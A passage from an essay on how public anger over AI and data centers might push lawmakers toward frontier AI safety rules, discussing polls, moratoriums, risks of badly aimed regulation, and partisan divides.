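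Their exchange does show a problem with using data center halts to gain time for safety work. Kokotajlo's estimate depends on stopping at the right moment, while a local halt begins when residents get angry and ends when the moratorium expires. It may delay a model that poses little danger and end before a dangerous one arrives. Companies also aren't required to use the extra weeks for safety work.

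Public anger may help most by making politicians willing to act. Jasmine Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, found that within a month in early 2026, people in Washington went from complaining that policymakers were paralysed to scrambling for AI plans. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, noted that governors from both parties, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, had become more sceptical of data centers as the election approached.

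Legislators can require a particular test for frontier models without voters demanding it, as long as they know voters won't punish them for it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. On the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and another 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

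It is easy to agree with a pollster, and these majorities might shrink once the industry advertised against a specific bill. But they now give politicians who worry more about donors than voters a good reason to reconsider. Those politicians can then only support the proposals that are ready, so experts still have to write the bills.

### How anger could make the risks worse

A badly aimed law could use up the time of the few people who know how to make AI safe. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay written as short stories, describes a safety researcher who suspects that her company's new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to work instead on a minor fault in the model's face recognition, because the regulator won't approve the model until she fixes it. The rules are older than the technique that worries her, and nobody has updated them.

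The story illustrates the danger but doesn't show how often it would happen. A rich company can hire more people to handle chatbot age checks, and lawyers or ordinary engineers can do much of that work. The danger is greater when a rule requires frontier safety specialists, who are scarce. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by letting an agency update the tests, as New York's new office can.

Strict laws could also push development to countries with weaker safeguards. In another of the essay's stories, the United States bans advanced AI out of fear, researchers leave for India and Australia, and China continues its own work. The danger returns within one to four years, and the United States has less influence over it. Sun reports a milder complaint from friends in the industry, that data center moratoriums will only move construction abroad.

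A shortage of computing capacity abroad makes it difficult for frontier AI companies to leave the United States for now, but a total American ban would give other countries a strong reason to build more capacity. Testing and reporting requirements are much less likely to drive a company away, because complying costs little compared with losing American customers.

The last danger is that AI safety becomes a party issue. Democrats and Republicans are still fairly close on some questions. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. The gap is wider on other questions. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent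 of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

On AI, the parties in Congress disagree most about data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rates each member from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. But Lundry reports that 62 percent of Republican voters opposed a data center in their own community.

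This is a problem for the strategy of adding safety clauses to data center bills. Such a bill is popular, but it would tie frontier safety to the AI question that most divides the two parties in Congress. With Democrats controlling both chambers from January and a Republican president able to veto their bills, a separate bill on testing and reporting may have a better chance of becoming law, even though fewer voters would notice it.
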